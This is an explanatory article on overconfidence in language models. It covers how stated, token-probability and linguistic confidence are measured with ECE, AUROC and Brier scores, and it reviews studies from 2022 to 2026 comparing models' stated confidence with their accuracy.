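# Overconfidence in language models and the relation between verbalised confidence and abstention

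## How confidence and overconfidence are measured

A language model is overconfident when its average confidence in its answers, over many questions, is higher than the share of those answers that are correct. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a person who cannot check an answer has to rely on whatever signs of certainty come with it. Since about 2020, researchers have studied those signs by asking models to give their confidence as a percentage, grading the certainty of their wording, and counting how often they decline to answer, which is called abstention. Replies of "60% sure" and "I don't know" both look like admissions of doubt, but they are not necessarily the same behaviour. Most experiments that measure both in the same model date from 2026, and they use a few measures from weather forecasting and machine learning.

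### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write the probability of token y after the text x as

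P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ_z exp(L(z; x))

where L is the logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and only three tokens are possible: "Canberra" with a logit of 2, "Sydney" with 1 and "Melbourne" with 0. The formula gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. With random drawing, this model would answer "Sydney" about one time in four.

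### Where uncertainty shows

Researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to its words, the confidence stated in its output, and whether it answers at all.

**Token-probability confidence** is computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single token, and Plaut and colleagues used the probability of the chosen letter. Longer answers require combining several probabilities. Multiplying them penalises length, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the geometric mean. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.60. The score still applies to one particular wording, so a correct answer can score low if the probability is split between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". The score also depends on the text before the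 answer. When Kim and Kang held the answers fixed and replaced a bare question with the prompt that had produced them, the average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

**Verbalised confidence** is the model's own statement, as a number or a labelled class, of how likely its answer is to be correct. The experimenter asks for it in the prompt, for instance by requesting a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models give a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question and rescaled the numbers if they did not add up to one. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) also tried five labels from "certain" to "no idea", each with a fixed probability. For models that write out their reasoning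 first, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe the output as a triple (r, a, c): a reasoning trace, an answer, and a confidence that the model writes last, with the reasoning and answer already in its context.

The model generates the stated "90%" token by token, as it generated the answer, and no step in the calculation above copies the probability of "Canberra" into that percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which advocates a different kind of model for numerical work, argues that training on text teaches a model how people talk about confidence but not how often they are right. That may well be true, but a number learned by imitation can still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and testing is needed to find out whether it is.

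**Linguistic confidence** is the certainty that ordinary phrases such as "certainly", "I think" and "it could be" convey when nobody has asked for a number. It has no natural scale, so researchers have to sort the phrases by strength before comparing them with accuracy.

**Abstention** here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, not because a request is harmful. An experimenter can wait for a spontaneous "I don't know" or let the model pass under a known scoring rule. Ghosh and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, took away two for a wrong one and gave nothing for a pass. Such penalties determine the answer threshold, the confidence above which answering is the better choice. Plaut and colleagues instead withheld any answer whose token probability fell below a cut-off, which tests whether the probabilities are useful but not whether the model would have declined by itself.

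An abstention also gives less information about a model's confidence than a percentage does. At best, it shows that the confidence fell below some threshold. The calibration measures below need a number for every answer, so researchers measure abstention mainly by coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and the accuracy of those answers.

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without relying on what it states in its reply. They can sample several answers to one question and measure how much they agree, or train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. Researchers mostly use these estimates for comparison with the confidence the model states.

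### Calibration and the expected calibration error

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Their subject was networks that classify images and documents, but studies of language models have taken over their way of measuring. A finite test cannot check the condition at every value of p. Guo and colleagues therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

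ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, acc_m is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_m is the bin's mean confidence. Guo and colleagues credit the formula to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, though work on language models usually cites the 2017 paper for it.

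For example, a model might answer 100 questions, stating 95% confidence on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40. It gets 42 of the first group right and 20 of the second.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 85% on average | 100 | 62 | 62% | 0.23 | ECE = 0.23 |

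The figure depends on how answers are binned and graded. Going from 15 bins to 10 lowered the ECE of Ghosh and colleagues' probes from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same data. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins plus an eleventh for answers stated at exactly 100%. The grading rule matters more. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, accuracy fell by about 0.11 on average, and a fall like that makes the same stated confidence look more excessive. If a stricter grader rejected 5 of the 62 right answers in the example, the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from 23 points to 28.

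### Overconfidence as a property of many answers

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because the formula discards the sign of each gap. Michael and colleagues therefore measure overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy over a whole set of questions. In the example, overconfidence is 0.85 − 0.62 = +0.23, which equals the ECE only because the model's confidence is too high in both groups.

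Overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others when accuracy is subtracted from mean confidence, but both increase the ECE. For example, a model might state 90% confidence on 50 questions and get 35 right, then state 60% on another 50 and get 40 right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so it is not overconfident by the definition above, yet its ECE is 0.20. *V-ECE* (2026) separates the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts, which would each be 0.10 here.

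A single confident error, such as a screenshot of a chatbot insisting on a falsehood, does not show that a model is overconfident. A calibrated model is wrong on about one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, so if it gives ten such answers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong (assuming the errors are independent). The 60 answers in the example do show overconfidence, because a calibrated model would get about 3 of them wrong and this one gets 18 wrong.

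Some studies use "overconfidence" differently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an "overconfidence rate", the share of strongly worded answers that are incorrect. If the answers at 95% count as strongly worded, the example has a rate of 18 in 60, or 30%. This rate is useful to someone who relies on strong wording, but it isn't comparable to the 23-point gap, because even a perfectly calibrated model has a rate above zero unless its strongly worded answers are always right.

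### Discrimination

Confidence helps a person decide which answers to check if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and the usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off is lowered. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

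AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all right–wrong pairs

The example has 62 right and 38 wrong answers, which make 2,356 pairs. In 840 of them (42 × 20), the right answer has 95% and the wrong one 70%. Another 1,156 pairs are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (840 + 578) / 2,356, or about 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The treatment of ties matters for verbalised confidence because models tend to use only a few round values. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prints a version of the formula that counts only strict wins, which taken literally would give the same model 0.36.

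A model can score perfectly on calibration or discrimination and still do badly on the other. Suppose the model states 62%, its average accuracy, on every one of the 100 questions. All the answers fall into one bin whose confidence equals its accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But all pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the stated confidence doesn't help identify the 38 errors. *CALIBER* (2026) and Wang and colleagues both warn against reporting ECE alone for this reason. Plaut and colleagues describe the reverse case, a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. This model is badly calibrated, but a cut-off at 0.85 removes every error.

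*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for stated confidence because the numbers are often on the wrong scale, but their order may still be informative. That makes sense for an engineer who can use graded answers to choose a cut-off. But someone who reads "95%" beside a single answer has only that number to go on, so they need the scale to be right.

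### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_j (c_j − z_j)²

with c_j the confidence in answer j, and z_j equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. An answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum when it is right and 0.9025 when it is wrong. If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at c = p. Exaggerating therefore never pays on average, and neither does false modesty. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper.

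Allan Murphy, in 1973, split the score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size, so lower is better. Resolution is the weighted squared distance of each group's accuracy from the overall accuracy, and it is higher when confidence better separates easy questions from hard ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. For the 100 questions, reliability is 0.0535, resolution is 0.0096 and uncertainty is 0.2356, which gives a Brier score of 0.280. The table compares that model with three others that give the same 62 right and 38 wrong answers and differ only in their stated confidence.

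| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers, 70% on 40 | +0.23 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.280 |
| 62% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| 70% on the same 60, 50% on the same 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.226 |
| 90% on right answers, 80% on wrong ones | +0.24 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.249 |

The model that always states 62% confidence gets a better Brier score than the original, even though its confidence carries no information about individual answers. The original loses more by overstating its confidence than it gains by giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct. Relabelling 95% as 70% and 70% as 50% removes the overstatement but leaves the AUROC at 0.60, and no other relabelling of the two values can raise it. Graded examples can correct this kind of overconfidence by showing how far to adjust the stated values.

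Stated confidence can behave much like the constant forecaster in real data. Ghosh and colleagues tested small models from a single family on 842 questions and compared stated confidence, after a calibration step, with agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), largely because its values clustered near the average accuracy. But it had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147).

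## Whether the percentages models state exceed their accuracy

In most experiments since 2023, language models have stated percentages that are higher, on average, than their accuracy. The gap ranges from a few percentage points to more than seventy, depending on the model and the test, though on easy questions many models state percentages below their accuracy. The earliest studies reported more favourable results, partly because they measured a different kind of confidence.

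### Experiments from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model can judge its own answers. They had the model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true. Their measure of confidence, called P(True), was the probability the model assigned to the word "True". They also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability of getting a question right, estimated without reference to any particular answer. Large models did fairly well at both, though P(IK) was less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Neither measure is verbalised confidence, because the model doesn't write either number in its reply.

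In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans had a model write out its confidence. Xiong, Hu and colleagues note in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) that Lin and colleagues mainly trained the model on datasets that supplied the confidence to state. The work therefore showed that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence, but left open what an ordinary chatbot does when simply asked for its confidence.

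*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five chat models fine-tuned on human ratings of their replies. The test used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of that share with that of the percentage the model stated along with a single guess.

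| Model | TriviaQA: sampled / stated | SciQ: sampled / stated | TruthfulQA: sampled / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

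The stated percentage had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It did better still when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each: GPT-4's error on SciQ then fell to 0.056. (Tian and colleagues describe the gap in each bin as squared, so their values may not be comparable with the ECE in other studies.)

Xiong and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in the same year. They asked five models to answer questions from eight datasets and state their confidence in each answer. The subjects included arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most of the stated values lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and in the examples they plotted, accuracy was far below confidence. The average ECE was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.461 for Vicuna, 0.436 for Llama 2, 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. Stated confidence also hardly separated right answers from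 wrong ones, and even GPT-4 had an average AUROC of only 0.627.

The two results are compatible because they use different standards of comparison. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated percentages were better calibrated than another estimate of the same model's confidence, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether they matched accuracy. In Tian's comparison, ChatGPT's calibration error on TruthfulQA fell from 0.451 to 0.389, so most of the error remained. The questions also differed. GPT-4's error of 0.024 came from trivia, while its ECE in Xiong's study was 0.310 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt did not ask it to work step by step.

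When Xiong and colleagues did ask for step-by-step working, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence on every one of those problems and solved 93.6% of them. Its ECE dropped to 0.064 because its accuracy rose, while its stated confidence did not change.

Later work has left Tian's comparison unsettled. Kim and Kang repeated it with five open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on four datasets, for 20 combinations. They read the token probabilities both after the bare question and after the confidence prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this choice changed whether the token probabilities or the stated percentages had the lower ECE. The stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.433, about what Xiong and colleagues had found for Llama 2 three years earlier.

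### Eleven models on six tests

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent tests. They preregistered it, publishing their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. They gave six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

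That nine-point gap is an average over very different tests. The table gives the mean for each test across the eleven models, calculated from Michael and colleagues' results for each model.

| Test | Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | questions about a reading passage | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |
| SciQ | science questions, four options | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
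| LifeEval | estimating a person's age at death | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| HaluEval | rating an answer that the experimenters supplied | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the rest. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of questions. BoolQ supplied 2,503 of the 6,298 questions that remained after data cleaning, and the logic puzzles supplied 86.

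The models also fell into two groups on the logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models solved at least 95% of them. o3 was underconfident by 15 percentage points, and the other three were overconfident by 1 to 4. The remaining seven models solved between 29% and 45% and stated confidence of between 64% and 90%. GPT-4o, for instance, solved 36% and stated 86% confidence. Both groups were given the same puzzles, but only the group that did poorly on them was highly overconfident.

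On BoolQ, a more ordinary case, ten of the eleven models were overconfident by 8 to 17 points, even though they answered 69% to 85% of the questions correctly. The exception was again o3, which was underconfident by 3 to 22 points on four of the six tests and within 2 points of its accuracy on the other two. A model can therefore be badly calibrated without being overconfident, as o3 was on the reading questions, where it had an ECE of 0.22 because it stated 76% confidence and got 98% right.

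HaluEval should be considered separately because the models did not write the answers they rated. Half of the answers in the original set were deliberately false, and the prompt told the model that it had written the answers itself. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% of the answers were true. This is a serious failure to recognise false statements, but it is weaker evidence of how confident the model would be in its own answers.

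Michael and colleagues also left out 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. With thousands of responses, that can't have changed the averages much, but it means the figures cover only responses in which a model gave a definite answer.

### The hard-easy effect

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern in people, who are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. If hard tests produce overconfidence in language models too, the finding that models are overconfident may reflect the tests researchers choose.

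The effect can arise without any general bias towards certainty. Suppose a model states 75% confidence on every question, and gets 60% right on one test and 90% right on another of equal length. Its confidence matches its accuracy over both tests, but it is overconfident by 15 points on the hard test and underconfident by 15 on the easy one. A researcher who used only the hard test would report that the model is overconfident. A milder form of the effect occurs whenever confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. Researchers probably also tend to drop tests on which models already score very highly, which would skew published results towards hard tests.

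Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to separate difficulty from other differences between tests. In a typical question, the model must estimate the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, then state how likely its estimate is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the age already reached and the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. These changes vary the difficulty but not the subject, and the prompt contains everything that determines the difficulty.

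Nobody has to wait for the man to die to score the answer. US Social Security life tables give q_i(s), the chance that a person of sex s who has reached age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the chance that the true age at death falls within r years of the estimate k is

p(k, r | a, s) = Σ S_i(a, s) × q_i(s), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where S_i(a, s) is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. The experimenters can compare the stated confidence with this probability directly. They can also work out the best possible estimate for each question, whose chance of success averages 56.8%. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, close to that ceiling, so their estimates were good. Any large error had to lie in the confidence.

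With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The stated percentage rose by 46 points between the two margins, while the true probability rose by 82.

The models differed greatly in how much their overconfidence rose with difficulty. Michael and colleagues fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty, defined as one minus the best possible chance of success. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence is no greater on hard questions than on easy ones. A slope of about 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty, so overconfidence rises by a point for every point of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller chat model, had a slope of 0.996. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. The average ECE was 0.150 for the chat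 models and 0.037 for the reasoning models, a large difference given that both groups answered almost equally well.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the written reasoning for specific values from the tables, and it found strong signs of them in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. The hard-easy effect remained after they removed every response with even weak signs, but this left only 35 to 45 of the 751 questions for those three models, too few to say much. The result for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is more informative because 692 questions remained, and its slope barely changed (0.180 before, 0.177 after). Memorised tables therefore can't fully explain why reasoning models did better.

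Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, that stated confidence changed only slightly with difficulty. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares twelve models on a standard and a hard set of tasks. Stated confidence minus accuracy was higher on the hard set for all twelve, rising from +11 to +37 points for a GPT model and from −2.5 to +20 for a Claude model.

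Difficulty therefore accounts for much of the size of the gap and many of the differences between tests, but not all of the overconfidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, eleven of the twelve models were already overconfident on the standard tasks, by 10 to 41 points, and ten of Michael's eleven models were overconfident on true-or-false trivia that they mostly got right. No neutral mix of questions would give a model's "real" overconfidence, so a single figure such as nine points applies only to the test that produced it. The stated percentage is most inflated on the questions where the model is most likely to be wrong, which is unfortunate for users.

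### Small models on hard questions

The largest gaps appear when weak models face difficult tests. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, examined five small open models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters. One of their tests was MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions with ten options each. The models got 16% to 29% right, where blind guessing would get 10%. Their stated confidence was close to certainty, 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

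On the same questions, the models' stated confidence exceeded their token-probability confidence by 25 to 60 points. The ECE of Llama 3.2 3B was 0.085 when computed from token probabilities and 0.625 when computed from the stated numbers. At least for this model on this test, the token probabilities contained a fairly accurate signal of uncertainty that was missing from the percentages it wrote.

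Grading errors might account for part of the gap of 60 to 78 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that a grader that checked only the first character of a reply cut measured accuracy on another test, ARC-Challenge, by 72% to 88% when the models reasoned before answering. The answers were mostly right but came at the end of the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee used the same rule for MMLU-Pro, so any replies there that began with reasoning would have lowered measured accuracy too.

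On four easier tests, including sentiment and news classification, the stated numbers were sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities and sometimes worse, so which is better calibrated depends on the task. This comparison doesn't show whether the stated numbers were too high.

Other evidence suggests that small models are often overconfident on easier material as well. In Kim and Kang's study, average stated confidence was above accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, excluding those with TruthfulQA. In Michael's study, Llama 3.1 8B was the only model overconfident on all six tests, including the two on which nearly every other model was underconfident. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by amounts ranging from about 2 points on the reading questions to 55 on the logic puzzles.

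### How much depends on the prompt

The most serious objection to all these figures is that the percentage a model states depends on how the experimenter asks for it. If a different wording produced a very different percentage, it would be hard to say which was the model's confidence, and overconfidence might result from one common way of asking.

Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ varied about fivefold depending on how they asked for its confidence. The ECE was 0.234 when ChatGPT gave one guess and a probability together, and 0.340 when a second message asked for the probability. It was 0.323 when ChatGPT was asked to reason before answering and then give a probability, and 0.065 when it was asked for four guesses with their probabilities. When ChatGPT chose from phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain", which the researchers converted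 to numbers using a survey of 123 people, the ECE was 0.166.

Changing the prompt can change a model's answer as well as its stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) therefore held each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in seven ways. They varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and whether the model used numbers or set phrases, then measured how much the results varied. Across nine models, stated confidence was more sensitive to wording than the four other methods tested, which included token probabilities and P(True). In one example, GPT-4o's confidence in a single answer about a children's television series ranged from 5% to 95%. The larger models were generally less sensitive to wording than the small ones.

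*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports that stated confidence changed with the format used to elicit it in its experiments, and advises against using stated confidence alone to decide which answers to trust. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its replies on sentiment classification under one rewording of the task. If a program discards unreadable replies, the calibration figure describes only the remaining ones.

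The wording of an answer also affects the confidence a model states. Kim and Kang gave models answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. On TriviaQA, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 11 points. Models rated correct answers only 6 points higher than plausible wrong ones, and gave both the same number in 46% of the pairs. On questions a model had got wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 4 points higher than another model's, although the prompt did not identify the source of either.

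This spread makes any exact figure doubtful, but it doesn't show that the direction of the error depends on the wording. Karmakar and Chatterjee repeated their measurement with a prompt that used a different scale, phrasing and output format. All five models still stated confidence far above their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and the gap changed by less than 10 points for four of them. Xia and colleagues describe a Mistral model that wrongly named the winner of a season of *Dancing with the Stars*, and its confidence in that answer was at least 80% under every wording.

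What models are asked to rate also makes a difference. In *Beyond Confidence*, all twelve models gave lower estimates of success on the standard tasks when they rated their ability to do the task than when they rated their confidence. Rating ability reduced the gap from 11 points to less than 1 for the GPT model, but made almost no difference for the DeepSeek model (16 points against 15).

Some prompts remove most of the calibration error on some tests, as Tian's four-guess prompt did on science questions. But the same prompt left ChatGPT with an ECE of 0.203 on TruthfulQA, and no wording in these studies made stated confidence reliable everywhere. A 60-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy is good evidence of overconfidence if it remains under a second phrasing, while a 5-point gap under a single prompt is weak evidence because a change of scale or key word might reverse it.

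### Stronger and newer models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest models in these studies. It used 200 multiple-choice questions, written by hand and kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong answer, and a quarter ask for exact words from well-known books. The rest ask for facts that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100%, with refusals counted as random guesses at 25% confidence.

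The main measure was the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best result, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a baseline of 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence. Five models did worse than this baseline.

The baseline is harder to beat than it looks because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A forecaster who is right 25% of the time and always states 25% gets a better score than one who is right 58% of the time and always states 58%. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who has the model's accuracy, p, and states it on every question. That forecaster's score is p(1 − p), which the table includes for seven of the models.

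| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of a constant forecaster with the same accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
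| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The top four models clearly beat the constant forecaster, which gives every answer the same percentage, so their percentages carried information about which answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as the constant forecaster, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and exact wording.

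Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Within Anthropic's Opus line, the Brier score improved from 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6, and accuracy also rose. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5 scored slightly worse at its low reasoning setting (0.141) than at its standard (0.117) and high (0.121) settings, but the scores varied enough from run to run that the difference may not mean much.

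One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. This helps show how hard the questions are, but one person is too few to compare models with people in general.

On the unknowable questions, many models stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among the four options, so the instructions may have influenced the number as much as any estimate the model made. The underconfidence on these questions is therefore less informative than Flash-Lite's overconfidence on spatial puzzles, where the prompt suggested no particular value.

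The evidence of overconfidence is strongest for open models below about 10 billion parameters. It appears in several independent studies of factual and academic questions, and on MMLU-Pro it persisted when the prompt changed. Most larger models released up to 2025 were also overconfident, at least on trivia and on reasoning problems they often got wrong, though o3 was an exception. Overconfidence is doubtful for the strongest models of early 2026, since one of the two best performers on ConfidenceBench tended to be underconfident. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions with one checkable answer, usually in English, so it may not apply to percentages attached to long reports or advice.

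## Whether models sound more certain than they should

Few people ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, so they judge its certainty from its wording. Linguists call words that express degrees of certainty epistemic markers. Hedges, such as "I think" and "possibly", weaken a claim, and strengtheners, such as "definitely" and "I'm sure", reinforce it. Many answers contain neither, but most readers will probably still take a plain statement like "The capital is Canberra" as confident.

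Researchers compare how certain a model sounds either with how often it is right or with its internal uncertainty, and a model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. Both comparisons require converting the model's expressions of confidence into numbers.

### Turning phrases into probabilities

Researchers usually convert phrases into probabilities by asking people what the phrases mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined surveys from psychology and decision research into a table of 115 phrases. On average, people put "very likely" at 85%, "likely" at 66%, "I think it's" at 63%, "maybe" at 45% and "unlikely" at 20%. The surveys used different scales, and the combined values are rough. For example, "absolutely certain" is at 92%, lower than "certain" at 96%, and "don't know" is at 43%.

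An average also hides disagreement, because one reader may take "maybe" to mean 30% and another 60%. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, therefore represent each phrase by a curve over all confidence levels from 0 to 1. They use Beta distributions, a family of curves with two parameters, and fit them to surveys such as one of radiologists. Their illustration for "maybe" is Beta(2, 2), whose height at confidence s is 6s(1 − s). The curve peaks at 50% and falls to zero at both ends. The area under it up to s is 3s² − 2s³, which gives the share of the phrase that belongs to each range of confidence:

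| Confidence | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each "maybe" | 10.4% | 24.8% | 29.6% | 24.8% | 10.4% |

Wang, Lam and colleagues spread each "maybe" over the bins in this way when they calculate the ECE. Suppose a model says "maybe" about all of its 100 answers and gets 50 right. If "maybe" means exactly 50%, the ECE is zero. If each "maybe" is instead spread over the bins according to the curve, accuracy is still 50% in every bin, but the outer bins stand for confidence far from 50%, so the ECE is about 0.19 with many narrow bins. This method counts the phrase's vagueness as calibration error, so the result isn't comparable with an ECE computed from percentages.

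The method also corrects overconfidence by changing phrases instead of numbers. For example, it might replace 30% of a model's uses of "likely" with "maybe".

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also fits Beta distributions, but language models supply the phrases, write 20 sentences using each one and score them. This is cheaper than a survey, but the distributions describe how models interpret the phrases, which people may interpret differently.

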